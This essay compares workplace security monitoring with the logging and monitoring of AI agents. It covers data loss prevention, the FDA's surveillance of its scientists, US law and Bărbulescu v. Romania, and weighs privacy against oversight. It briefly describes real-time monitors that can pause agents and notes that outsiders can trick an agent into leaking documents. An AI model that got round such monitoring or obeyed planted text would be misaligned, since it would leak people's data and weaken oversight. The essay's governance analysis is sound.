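# Workplace Security Monitoring as a Precedent for Overseeing AI Agents

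## What workplace security tools read, and what AI oversight would read

In workplace security monitoring, an employer inspects its staff's messages, files and network traffic to stop data leaks, fraud and break-ins. Software does most of this inspection. It compares a message with a set of rules and, when something matches, blocks the message or raises a flag, an automated alert that a security analyst may follow up. Employers built these systems to watch people, but many now also run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as files, email or code. To find out what an agent did, an employer needs a record of its actions, and that record also shows what the people around the agent wrote and asked for.

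Workplace security monitoring looks like a precedent for overseeing AI agents, but how good a precedent depends on what each kind of tool reads and who sees the result. Both kinds of record have already caused disputes, including a US agency's hunt for the source of a leak and a 2026 quarrel over who stores business customers' AI logs.

### The tools employers already use

Communications monitoring, the automated or human reading of messages that staff send on an employer's systems, usually involves several products at once.

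Data loss prevention is software that scans messages and files for sensitive content and blocks or reports its transfer. The simplest rules match patterns, such as a sixteen-digit number that passes the arithmetic check for payment cards. Others compare an attachment with digital fingerprints of confidential documents, so the software can recognise a page of a merger plan even after someone pastes it into a new file. To catch one such page, the software has to scan every message. Most messages contain no match and are delivered, often without the software keeping a copy.

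An insider-risk tool analyses behaviour more than text. It combines records of a person's activity (log-ins, downloads, printing, sometimes personnel data) to estimate whether that person threatens their own organisation. Suppose an engineer hands in his notice, downloads ten times his usual number of files and copies them to a memory stick. Each event could have an innocent explanation, but together they raise his risk score, and an analyst reviews the case. The score is a judgement about the engineer that none of the underlying records contained.

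A message archive keeps copies of the emails and chats that staff send and receive, so that lawyers, auditors or investigators can search them later. The employer chooses how long to keep the copies (the retention period), though in some industries the law sets a minimum. A given copy may go unopened for years.

Employers can also inspect encrypted traffic on computers they control. Encryption normally hides the content of a web page or message from everyone between the two ends of a connection. To get around this, the employer installs its own certificate, a digital credential that makes the browser trust the employer's server, and routes all traffic through that server. The server decrypts the traffic, lets other software scan it, encrypts it again and passes it on. The browser still shows the connection as secure. The server can also read personal webmail and health sites unless the employer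 has exempted them.

Reliable figures on these tools are scarce, and many of the published numbers come from companies that sell them. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* is a better source. It found that 33% of businesses and 28% of charities monitored user activity. Among businesses, this was the least common of the fifteen controls listed. A similar share, 32%, had used tools designed for security monitoring in the previous twelve months. Both practices were more common among medium and large businesses. More than half of the 2,112 businesses surveyed were micro businesses, with fewer than ten staff, so the share of employees who are monitored is probably higher than the share of employers who monitor them. Neither figure measures how many employers read the content of messages, because monitoring "user activity" can mean recording only log-in times.

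The nearest evidence on monitoring the content of workplace communications concerns management software. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about tools that included those monitoring the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), reports that 55% of US firms do this, against 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan. Such tools can serve purposes other than security, such as scoring call-centre operators' politeness, so these figures are little guide to the use of security tools, but they show how widely normal practice can differ between countries. Broader definitions of monitoring give higher figures. Equitable Growth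 (2026), a US research organisation, reports a 2024 survey in which 69% of US workers described at least one form of electronic monitoring at work.

### What an agent's log holds

An interaction log is the stored record of what somebody asked an AI system, what it answered and which tools it used. An agent's log can run to many pages. It may open with the employer's standing instructions and the user's request, followed by each use of a tool, such as a mailbox search, and what the tool returned. In between there may be a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, also consider the agent's criticism of its own work and its management of memory worth logging. They point out that copies can build up in more than one place. The company that runs the agent can see everything that goes in and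 out, while the supplier of a tool sees the requests that reach that tool.

For example, an employee who has fallen out with her manager asks an agent with access to her mailbox to draft a complaint to the personnel department. The agent searches for the manager's name and opens a few dozen messages, including emails in which two colleagues describe a meeting that went badly. It also comes across several confirmations of hospital appointments. In its chain of thought, it infers that she is ill and that the complaint should perhaps mention the manager's refusal to change her hours, and then it writes the draft.

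The log now holds her request, her colleagues' emails and the inference about her health. The older tools would have recorded only some of this.

| Record | What it would hold of the mailbox example |
|---|---|
| Data loss prevention | The complaint, as she sends it, and only if a rule matches |
| Insider-risk tool | A burst of mailbox searches, perhaps as a higher risk score |
| Message archive | The colleagues' original emails, and the complaint if she sends it |
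| Inspection of encrypted traffic | Her request and the reply, if they travel to an outside AI service through the employer's server |
| The agent's log | Her request, the searches, the emails the agent opened, the inference that she is ill, and every draft |

Her employer probably already had the colleagues' emails in its archive. It did not have her request, which shows what she was considering before she acted. If she reads the draft, changes her mind and closes the window, an email archive may contain no trace of the complaint, but the log contains all of it. (Software that records keystrokes could also catch an abandoned draft, but only if she had typed it herself.) The inference about her illness is stranger, because no person wrote it, she may never see it, and it could be wrong, since the appointments might be her son's.

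Two organisations may hold this log: the provider, which supplies the AI model, and the deployer, which uses it and is here her employer. Either could store the log without examining it or acting on it, because logging, analysis and enforcement are separate steps. Logging stores the record. In analysis, software checks the record for signs of misuse, or a person reads the text, which is called human review. In enforcement, the system responds to the finding by blocking an email or pausing the agent, or a manager opens a disciplinary case.

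An organisation can take one of these steps without the others. A message archive, for example, logs messages with almost no analysis. Analysis can also happen without logging, which Chan and colleagues compare to a messaging app that filters out harmful messages immediately but keeps no chat history. They note that by 2024 some cloud companies were already offering certain customers language models with no logging, subject to live checks for abuse. However, Google's no-logging offer at the time kept logs for 72 hours. In the mailbox example, the employer could have software check that the agent sends none of her mail outside the company, without storing anything. It could also deny the agent permission to send mail, which would rule out a leak by email without anyone having to read anything.

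### The argument from precedent

The case for reading everything AI agents do rests partly on precedent, since employers already read staff messages for security. Agents have similar access to the same mailboxes and files, and they pose similar risks. An agent can leak a document much as an employee can, by mistake or because an outsider has tricked it. As software, an agent also has a weaker claim to privacy than any person, so reading everything it does should be at least as acceptable as reading what staff write.

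Scholars of AI governance make parts of the same comparison. Chan and colleagues observe that employers supervise staff, shareholders audit managers and citizens request government records, and that in each case those who delegate work need information about those who do it. They suggest that AI agents involved in financial trading might face monitoring at least as strict as the rules for human traders. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes the comparison through law and economics. In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another and knows more about its own conduct than the other does. Monitoring is one standard remedy. An employer with an AI agent is in much the same position as an employer with a new employee whose work it cannot see.

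Still, several steps in the argument are open to doubt, beginning with the claim about what employers already do. Only a third of UK businesses report monitoring user activity. An employer whose tools could read every message may look at only a handful a year. And if the baseline is reading content, American office workers are much more familiar with it than European ones.

Even where monitoring is common, staff may tolerate it without accepting it. In *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor*, an essay for the Prindle Institute, the philosopher Evan Arnet (2026) responds to the usual defences of the practice. One is that employees who dislike monitoring can leave, but they may be unable to if the labour market is slow or every firm in the industry monitors. Another is that employers own the computers, but ownership has limits, and the law does not let people booby-trap their own houses.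 Arnet is writing about productivity monitoring. Security is a stronger reason to monitor, because a stolen customer database also hurts people outside the firm. But consent is equally weak in both cases, because an employee who needs the job cannot easily refuse the security software.

The argument also depends more than it seems to on the monitoring being "for security". A security team that may read a message to find malware is not obviously allowed to pass it to the personnel department. Function creep is the use of data or a system beyond the purpose that justified it, and stored data makes it easy. In Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, the psychologist Cornelius König describes firms that collect data because they have the technology and end up with terabytes they have no plan for. Michele Molè, who studies employment law, adds that firms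 that install off-the-shelf monitoring apps may hand control of the data to an outside company. The article also covers a 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid, a management researcher, of studies with more than 23,000 subjects, which found no correlation between levels of monitoring and performance. That result concerns productivity and does not address security, but it suggests that employers monitor on weaker evidence than one might expect, and that their use of monitoring is a poor guide to whether it works.

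AI agents resemble employees in their access, but they work faster. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices. This strengthens the case for keeping records and having software check them as they arrive. But Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will be enough for systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no employee matches. A supervisor can learn something about a clerk by reading a sample of the clerk's letters. If an agent handles ten thousand messages overnight, a sample of the same size may miss the one that matters, and reading them all would require another machine.

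The argument is weakest on privacy. Even if the agent has no privacy to lose, the log in the mailbox example contains information about a woman's health, her quarrel with her manager, and two colleagues who never used the agent. Chan and colleagues write that if agents stand in for people across many activities, "information about those agents might be tantamount to information about the users". The agent's weak claim to privacy therefore resolves little of the privacy concern, because the people in its log still have their own claims.

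Last, the conclusion covers "everything", which is more than the precedent covers. Data loss prevention tools scan every message but need not keep them, and archives keep messages but not the reasoning behind them. Someone can accept both without agreeing to a permanent, searchable record of each request and each inference. The precedent can support some reading of agents' logs, but reading all of them needs further argument.

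### Two ways to judge a flow of information

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, developed at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Its description includes the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or under legal compulsion. Changing any of these may break the norms. For example, a doctor whose patient reports a lump can appropriately tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer would clearly be wrong.

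In the mailbox example, the hospital sent appointment times to a patient. When her agent reads them on her behalf, one could say that the information has not left her. When a security analyst or a reviewer at the AI provider reads them in the log, the information has reached a new recipient, and the terms on which it was shared have changed. The complaint raises a similar problem. Staff expect the personnel department to receive it in confidence, but a systems administrator who is friendly with the manager may see it first in the log. The theory does not rule out all monitoring, though. A malware scan of the same mailbox fits what most people expect of an office email system.

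Critics of the theory have noticed that, because norms partly follow practice, it might seem to approve whatever has become usual. If enough employers read agents' logs, reading them becomes the norm. Nissenbaum answers that a breach of existing norms only raises a presumption against the new flow of information. The next step is to ask whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, and how it affects people's interests and freedoms. A personnel department exists partly so that staff can complain safely, and a log that scares them out of complaining defeats that purpose even after everyone has got used to it.

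The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, took a harder line in May 2014, when it published a consensus document, RFC 7258, calling pervasive monitoring an attack. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines such monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that gathers the content of communications or data about them, such as headers. It differs from other surveillance because it collects data indiscriminately and on a very large scale, though its techniques need not be new. Robachevsky (2014), in *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack*, linked the document to the surveillance that had come to light over the previous year, when Edward Snowden made his disclosures about US intelligence agencies.

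"Attack" here is a technical term for behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement and regardless of motive. Farrell and Tschofenig reason that governments, companies and criminals can all use the same methods, so a protocol cannot stop criminals while allowing well-meaning monitors, "no matter how benevolent some might consider them to be". Designers should therefore make pervasive monitoring difficult or infeasible for everyone where they can.

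Taken literally, the title would also condemn an employer that decrypts its staff's web traffic, but the document itself is more careful. It accepts that network managers need to observe traffic and that spam filters need to see the content of mail, and it rejects any remedy that would make networks unmanageable. It also covers only the design of protocols, leaving law and politics to others. It also matters whether the people being monitored have agreed. An employee who has read the company's monitoring policy may have agreed to it, in Arnet's thin sense of agreement, but the hospital that wrote to her has not.

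Contextual integrity depends on who receives information and on what terms, whereas a protocol designer has to plan for anyone who gets access, whatever their motive. AI logs call for the same planning. A complete log of an agent's work may be kept at first for safety, but a thief or a new manager with other priorities can read it too.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues take a position between these. They want more visibility, by which they mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They examine three ways of getting it but do not urge anyone to adopt them immediately.

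An agent identifier marks an output or a request as the work of an AI agent. It might be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. Designers have to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent took part. They can also attach an "agent card" with details such as safety test results, the agent's permissions and the goals its user gave it. The card can reveal more about the user than the mark does. In the mailbox example, few people would mind if the complaint carried a mark showing that an agent had helped. But if the card also gave the goal as "make the case against my manager", the personnel department would learn something the employee had not chosen to tell it.

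Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or stops problems. It suits clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, caps on usage, and a ban on sending out sensitive data. It can also watch for anomalies, or for many agents doing the same thing at once, which may overload a system even if each agent is harmless. A monitor could respond by pausing the agent until its user confirms the action, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The user could also ask for human review of the decision. But real-time monitoring catches only the problems it can recognise immediately.

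Activity logs fill that gap. They let investigators trace a harm back to a choice somebody made, and they can reveal problems that take months to appear. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and later assesses the people it hired. A bias in its judgement might show only across many decisions, perhaps only across many companies. To find it, somebody would have to keep logs long after a single agent has stopped running, and sometimes combine the logs of several agents. The best security reason for logging is therefore also a reason to keep logs for a long time, which leaves more time for function creep.

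This is why they warn about privacy. Agents may be easier to watch than people because all their activity passes through one company, and that company or a government could abuse its access. They propose matching the amount of data collected to the risk of the task, then limiting how much each viewer can see. A regulator might see only aggregate statistics. An investigator might see records without names, or might have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator, before opening an identifiable file. In the mailbox example, the security team could learn that an agent had opened forty emails and sent none, but would need a specific reason to read the draft.

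Chan and colleagues worry about concentrated power as much as privacy. Some people will run agents on rented computers, outside the services of the large AI companies. Cloud providers could monitor these agents, but a handful of firms dominate that market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Banks, websites and other services could also turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted company. Users would then feel strong pressure to choose those companies, however much the companies logged. Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards as a gentler start, and think business uses of agents may deserve more visibility than personal ones. That distinction is hard to apply to an office mailbox, which holds both business and personal messages.

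### Four questions for each case

Two companies could run the same agent with the same logging software and treat the employee in the mailbox example quite differently. The difference depends partly on why the company collects the records, since a log kept to catch leaks has a narrower justification than one kept to assess staff. It also depends on what the records contain, including material about people like her two colleagues, whom nobody meant to monitor. Another factor is who can read the records, which includes the provider's reviewers and the system administrators as well as the people named in the policy. The last is how people later use them, which nobody can know when logging starts.

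## How a leak inquiry at the US Food and Drug Administration reached protected complaints

In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, installed monitoring software on a scientist's laptop to find out who had leaked confidential information to the press. Over the next eighteen months the agency monitored five scientists. The software recorded private emails to members of Congress, journalists and lawyers, as well as drafts of a complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects government whistleblowers. An official review later found no evidence that anyone had set out to collect those messages, so the case shows that monitoring can capture protected complaints even when nobody plans it.

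### The leak and the software

The five scientists worked at the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which decides whether medical devices can be sold. From 2007, scientists there complained that managers were pushing through unsafe devices for detecting breast and colon cancer. They took their complaints to Congress and, in January 2009, to President-elect Obama's transition team. Newspapers reported the dispute and quoted internal FDA documents.

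The leaks were serious for the FDA whether or not the scientists were right about the devices, because manufacturers give the agency trade secrets when they apply for approval, and often even the existence of an application is confidential. On 28 March 2010 the New York Times reported that managers had favoured a General Electric application to use CT scans in colon cancer screening, despite scientists' objections. The article drew on scores of internal documents and quoted Robert Smith, a medical officer at the center. On 16 April lawyers for GE Healthcare asked the FDA to investigate.

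The most careful account of what followed is *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. The center's director asked its executive officer to find ways of identifying the source. She went to the FDA's chief information officer, whose staff proposed monitoring Smith's computer. The monitoring software was running by 22 April, six days after the date of GE's letter. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had considered another response.

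The FDA used two products. Spector took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords. EnCase copied a computer's memory, and the FDA used it mainly to retrieve files that reviewers had noticed in the screenshots. It also copied personal memory sticks that the scientists had plugged in. According to *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a staff report from the House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, EnCase recovered files that a scientist had deleted from a stick before plugging it in.

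Spector was an odd choice for this inquiry, because the leak had already happened and Spector could record only what the scientists did next. The contractor's team leader told the inspector general that leakers usually use personal webmail, which leaves few traces on a computer, so searching the computers for past activity would have found little. But another of the contractor's investigators told the committees' staff that old messages on the FDA's own servers could be searched, and that as far as he knew nobody had searched them.

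### How the search widened

The executive officer gave the contractor a single page of search terms, which listed "colonography", the letter K followed by a string of numbers, and the names of six colleagues. K-numbers label applications made under the faster of the FDA's two approval routes, so they would appear constantly in any device reviewer's ordinary work. The six names came from a separate complaint, in which supervisors suspected Smith of ghostwriting other people's reports, so the leak inquiry was also a personnel inquiry from the first day. The six included all four scientists whom the FDA later began to monitor.

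Spector recorded whatever was on the screen, regardless of the search terms, and the contractor's staff searched tens of thousands of screenshots by hand for relevant ones. A scientist's message to a congressional aide about the safety of a colonography device would match the terms just as well as a message sending GE's file to a reporter.

By 3 June the contractor had written an interim report based on two weeks of screenshots. It sorted people into "primary", "secondary", "ancillary" and "media outlet" subjects, and the ancillary group included a member of Congress and congressional staff. It noted that the secondary subjects were discussing "claims against HHS/FDA". The inquiry was now recording who discussed the agency's failings with whom, as well as who had leaked a file. Lichtblau and Shane (2012) reported in *In Vast Effort, F.D.A. Spied on E-Mails of Its Own Scientists* that the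 operation had identified 21 people, including journalists and outside medical researchers. Their New York Times article, which Truthout reprinted, said that early findings supplied names and keywords for later searches. When officials learned that one scientist might talk to the makers of a television documentary, they ordered a search for anything else on the subject.

The number of monitored computers grew in the same way. The FDA added the scientist Paul Hardy to the monitoring on 24 May and three others on 30 June, partly because of their email contacts with Smith.

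Nobody had authorised the monitoring in writing, and the officials involved disagreed about who had authorised it. The center's director told the committees' staff that the chief information officer had. The chief information officer testified that the center had asked whether monitoring was possible, her office had said yes, and "in my mind that was the authorization". The official in charge of information security called himself "a pass through". The contractors received no legal guidance, and no FDA policy covered monitoring staff. When the committees' staff asked the executive officer about messages to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel and private lawyers, she replied, "I thought monitoring was fair game."

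A lawyer would probably have spotted the problem quickly. On 23 April, a day after the software was installed, the FDA's own criminal investigators advised managers to send the matter to the inspector general, because the suspected leaker was involved in whistleblower proceedings. The inspector general declined the case in May, citing a lack of evidence of a crime and the law protecting whistleblowers. The monitoring was already under way by then, although The New York Times later reported that it began after this refusal. The only legal analysis the FDA could produce was a draft memo from that summer, whose latest version was dated 8 July. The inspector general opened an investigation at the end of July, after the center sent material from the monitoring, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

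The records also affected the scientists' jobs. The FDA put Smith on leave on 7 July and let his appointment expire at the end of the month. Over the next fifteen months it ended, or moved to end, the employment of three of the others, one of whom it later rehired temporarily. According to the article that Truthout reprinted, the intercepted emails had shown that some of the scientists were drafting a complaint to the Office of Special Counsel. Before they could file it, the agency let two of them go and suspended a third. The timing raises suspicion of retaliation but does not prove it. The director testified that managers had already tried to end Smith's contract two years earlier.

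### Exposure and defence

In 2011 the scientists discovered that the FDA had intercepted a few dozen of their emails, and they sued in September. The full scale of the surveillance emerged only because a contractor hired to turn the records into PDFs put about 80,000 pages on a public website in May 2012. Officials had ticked "no" on the order form when asked whether the files contained personal or sensitive information. One of the monitored scientists found the files with a Google search. The contractor told Congress that it had removed them after six days, but the New York Times reported that they stayed online until its reporters asked about them in July. The files included confidential documents on the design of imaging devices, the kind of information the monitoring was supposed to protect.

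The agency's chief operating officer gave its fullest defence to Congress in *Monitoring FDA Personnel's Use of Agency Information Technology Systems* (Harris, 2014). He said that the FDA cannot do its job unless companies trust it with their secrets. He cited Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist who received a five-year prison sentence for trading shares on confidential information about drug approvals. Harris also pointed out that the agency had warned staff about monitoring through a notice at every log-in, annual training and rules they had to sign.

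The monitoring did not solve the case that had prompted it. The director testified that he could not recall finding proof that Smith had given confidential information to the press. But the FDA did find other breaches, so the threat was real. In spring 2011 the center wrote to several companies to apologise because an employee had disclosed their information by email in July or August 2010, months after the New York Times article.

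FDA officials had also argued in 2012 that they collected the scientists' emails regardless of who the correspondents were. The inspector general accepted that they had not targeted Congress or the press, but blamed the indiscriminate collection for capturing correspondence with both. The officials' argument helps against a charge of spying on Congress, but it is a poor defence of the monitoring itself. It also applies only to how the messages were collected. People at the FDA then sorted them by correspondent, with separate files for many of the congressional aides.

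The inspector general thought the center's concern about leaks was reasonable, but criticised the FDA for not working out beforehand, with lawyers, whether such intrusive tools were lawful and appropriate. House Democrats relied on the inspector general at a hearing in February 2014. The Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014) overstates the finding, reporting that the inspector general concluded the surveillance itself was "reasonable". The committees' staff, working for the Republicans Darrell Issa and Charles Grassley, went further than the inspector general and called the surveillance unlawful to the extent that it covered messages to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. Grassley was not neutral, since the FDA had captured the emails of one of his former aides. Still, both reports describe the same basic failures: the FDA had no policy, got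 no legal advice in advance and set no real limit on what the software collected.

### What US law allows employers to read

The FDA's appeal to its log-in notice reflects how US law treats workplace monitoring. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intercept electronic messages without a court order, but employers can use several exceptions, including one for consent. An employee who clicks "OK" on a warning has arguably agreed to monitoring, and federal law requires only one party's consent, so the congressional aide who receives the email doesn't have to agree. Another exception covers monitoring in the ordinary course of business. Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, conclude that these exceptions leave much of today's monitoring without meaningful federal regulation. As of early 2026, Congress had passed no law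 specific to AI monitoring at work.

The Act also requires the government to get a subpoena or a warrant to obtain stored email from a provider such as Google. The FDA did not ask the providers for anything, because it could capture images of the messages on the scientists' screens. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had used the captured passwords to open a private account.

Government employers must also comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the Supreme Court held that public employees can have a reasonable expectation of privacy at work, depending on the practices of the workplace. A clear enough log-in notice can remove that expectation. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a case about text messages on a police officer's pager, the court did not decide whether the officer had a reasonable expectation of privacy.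 It upheld the search because it was justified at the outset and reasonable in scope. The FDA could probably have shown that its monitoring was justified at the outset, but the scope would have been harder to defend because the agency took a screenshot every few seconds for months.

The version of the notice that Smith saw in April 2010 allowed monitoring "for the purpose of protecting the rights and property of the FDA". A later version allowed it for "any lawful government purpose" and mentioned storage devices attached to the network. The former chief information officer recalled that the change came before the monitoring, but Harris dates it to the end of August 2010. If Harris is right, the FDA was copying Smith's memory sticks in May under a notice that did not mention them.

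State courts have sometimes protected employees more strongly. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that an employee could expect privacy in emails she sent her lawyer from a personal account on a company laptop. Adem and colleagues explain that the employer's monitoring policy was ambiguous and that the court did not treat ownership of the laptop as decisive. The court added that even a clear policy would not have entitled the company to read those emails.

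Connecticut and Delaware also require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, and since May 2022 New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice and get their acknowledgement. These state laws put little limit on what employers may read, whereas European courts treat notice as only one of several conditions for monitoring. A notice like the FDA's would meet most of the state laws' requirements, though those laws do not bind a federal agency.

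The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer can break the law by spying on this activity, even on its own email system. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, proposed a presumption against any monitoring that would tend to deter such activity. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, which left employees with the older case law. The FDA scientists could not have used the Act because it excludes government employees, and federal staff have a separate labour statute.

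The most important law for the scientists was the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which forbids federal agencies from punishing employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public health. Courts have applied it to disclosures to the press as well as to Congress. However, it generally does not protect public disclosures that the law specifically prohibits, such as an official revealing trade secrets. An internal memo sent to a newspaper might therefore be a protected disclosure or an illegal leak, depending on its contents, and a contractor searching screenshots for K-numbers could not judge which.

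No court decided whether the FDA's monitoring of the scientists was lawful. In *Hardy v. Hamburg* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said their allegations, if true, were "troubling", but dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. Federal employees generally have to take such complaints through an administrative process first.

### New rules, and monitoring since

In June 2012 the Office of Special Counsel sent guidance to all federal agencies with a cover memo from the White House budget office, *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies* (VanRoekel and Bershteyn, 2012). The guidance called monitoring designed to target disclosures to the Special Counsel or to inspectors general "highly problematic", and warned that deliberately targeting even a draft complaint could count as retaliation. It would have done little about the first months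 of the FDA's monitoring, when the agency collected protected messages without targeting them. It also left out messages to Congress, which the committees' staff complained about.

The FDA's parent department went further in June 2013. According to Harris, it banned monitoring that targets communications with Congress, union officials or private lawyers, as well as with the Special Counsel and law enforcement. If monitoring picked up such messages by accident, anyone passing them to the managers who had requested the monitoring needed written permission from the department's lawyers and other officials. That September the FDA issued an interim policy requiring written authorisation, legal review and narrow limits on time and scope. The inspector general was satisfied, but the committees' staff were not, because officials could still see protected messages and the policy contained no safeguard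 against retaliation.

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel issued another memo on the subject in February 2018, and its *Policies* list still included the memo in July 2026. Much less is public about how agencies monitor their staff now. Just Security's *What U.S. Federal Employees Should Know About Workplace Surveillance* advises workers to assume that someone may read anything on a work device. It warns that federal workers are "likely to have emails fed into AI", though it does not document a particular programme. It also notes that President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who normally receive whistleblowers' complaints. Rules that keep a complaint confidential on its way to an inspector general are less useful if staff do not trust the person who now holds the post.

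### Which safeguards would have worked, and what a log would have held

Written authorisation would have helped, mainly by making someone state what the FDA was trying to find out. A manager who had written "identify who gave GE's file to the New York Times" would have struggled to justify a list of people suspected of receiving ghostwritten reports. Legal review before the monitoring began would probably have helped more, because the FDA's own investigators raised the whistleblower problem within a day. A monthly review, which the FDA's commissioner asked for in 2012, would have forced managers to explain why the monitoring should continue for more than a year after Smith's employment ended.

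Filtering out protected messages, as the committees' staff recommended, is difficult. Software can skip emails addressed to Congress, but it may miss a draft complaint that has no address yet or a screenshot whose text is stored as an image. Smith was also a licensed attorney. According to the scientists' lawsuit, he was acting as counsel to several colleagues while they prepared their complaint, so their legal correspondence would have looked like ordinary messages between co-workers. Somebody has to read such messages to recognise them, and at the FDA one of the main readers worked for the center that the scientists were accusing. The most useful safeguard might have been to have people outside the center read the messages and pass on only evidence of a leak.

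If Smith had used an AI agent to prepare the complaint, the agent's log would have held every draft, as in the mailbox example, and perhaps the agent's reasoning about which managers to name. The log would have missed anything he wrote in his own webmail without the agent's help, whereas Spector did record that writing. But Spector recorded nothing before 22 April 2010, and an agent's log would already have existed when GE's letter arrived. Managers could have searched months of drafts, including those written before they suspected anyone, without installing anything.

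The same log could also have allowed a much narrower inquiry. With the kind of limited access that Chan and colleagues propose, investigators could have checked, without reading any of the complaint, whether the agent had sent GE's application outside the FDA.

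## Bărbulescu v. Romania and the European limits on reading employees' messages

A log-in notice like the FDA's would not be enough to justify monitoring in Europe, partly because of a case brought by Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer. His employer recorded his instant messages in 2007 and dismissed him for chatting at work. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. The court hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers more countries than the EU. Its ruling listed six factors that national courts should consider when an employer reads employees' messages, but did not forbid the practice.

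### What happened to Bărbulescu

As the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the company had asked Bărbulescu to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. Its rules banned personal use of office computers but did not mention monitoring. In early July 2007 the company circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed, partly for private use of the internet, the phone and the photocopier. The notice included the warning "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!" Bărbulescu signed it between 3 and 13 July. The company began recording his messages on 5 July, so he may not have seen the warning until after that.

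On the afternoon of 13 July the company summoned Bărbulescu, showed him charts of his internet use and asked him to explain it. He replied in writing that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes after the summons, the company produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five of the messages came from his personal account. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

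The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. One of them reasoned that reading the messages was the only way to check Bărbulescu's denial of any personal use. It also mentioned the risk of employees damaging the company's computers or leaking trade secrets. In January 2016 a chamber of the Strasbourg court agreed with Romania by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that rehears a few important cases, reversed that decision on 5 September 2017 by eleven votes to six.

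The Convention binds governments, not private companies, so the Grand Chamber had to decide whether Romania's courts had properly weighed Bărbulescu's privacy against the company's interests. It held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The Romanian courts had not established whether he knew about the monitoring in advance, or why the company needed to read the contents of his messages. The Grand Chamber dismissed the risks of damaged computers and leaked secrets as theoretical, because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to them. He had asked for €200,000 for the harm to his life and reputation, but received no damages and €1,365 for his costs.

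The six dissenting judges thought the majority had focused too narrowly on the employment courts. Bărbulescu could also have complained to the data protection authority or sued for damages, but did neither. The dissenters broadly accepted the majority's principles, including the six factors, so the factors have more support than the vote suggests.

### The six factors and the mailbox example

Suppose the employee in the mailbox example works for a European company that stores her agent's full log. A court would weigh the Strasbourg factors together, with no fixed threshold for passing, but each applies to a different part of what the company does.

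Employees should get notice before monitoring starts, and the notice should normally explain what kind of monitoring it is. A line in the staff handbook about "monitoring computer use" would probably fail, because few employees would guess that it covered an abandoned draft or a machine's inference about their health. The company could give the employee fair warning by explaining on the agent's opening screen that it stores requests, the emails the agent opens and the agent's reasoning. This would not help her two colleagues, who may have written their emails before the company had any agents.

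To assess the extent of monitoring, the court distinguishes between the flow of communications (who wrote to whom, and when) and their content. It also considers whether the employer monitored everything or only a part, for how long, and how many people saw the results. A full agent log is intrusive by these measures, since it holds the content of every request and may run indefinitely. The number of readers is the easiest factor to change. A log that two investigators can open is much less intrusive than one open to the whole IT department.

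The employer also needs a legitimate reason, and a stronger one to read the content of messages than to record their flow. The company with the agent starts with a better case than Bărbulescu's employer had, because the risk that an agent will leak mail is a good reason to record what it does. That risk is a weaker reason to read this employee's draft, because a general risk that agents leak is similar to the theoretical risks the judges rejected. If her agent had sent forty emails to an unknown address overnight, the company would have something specific to investigate.

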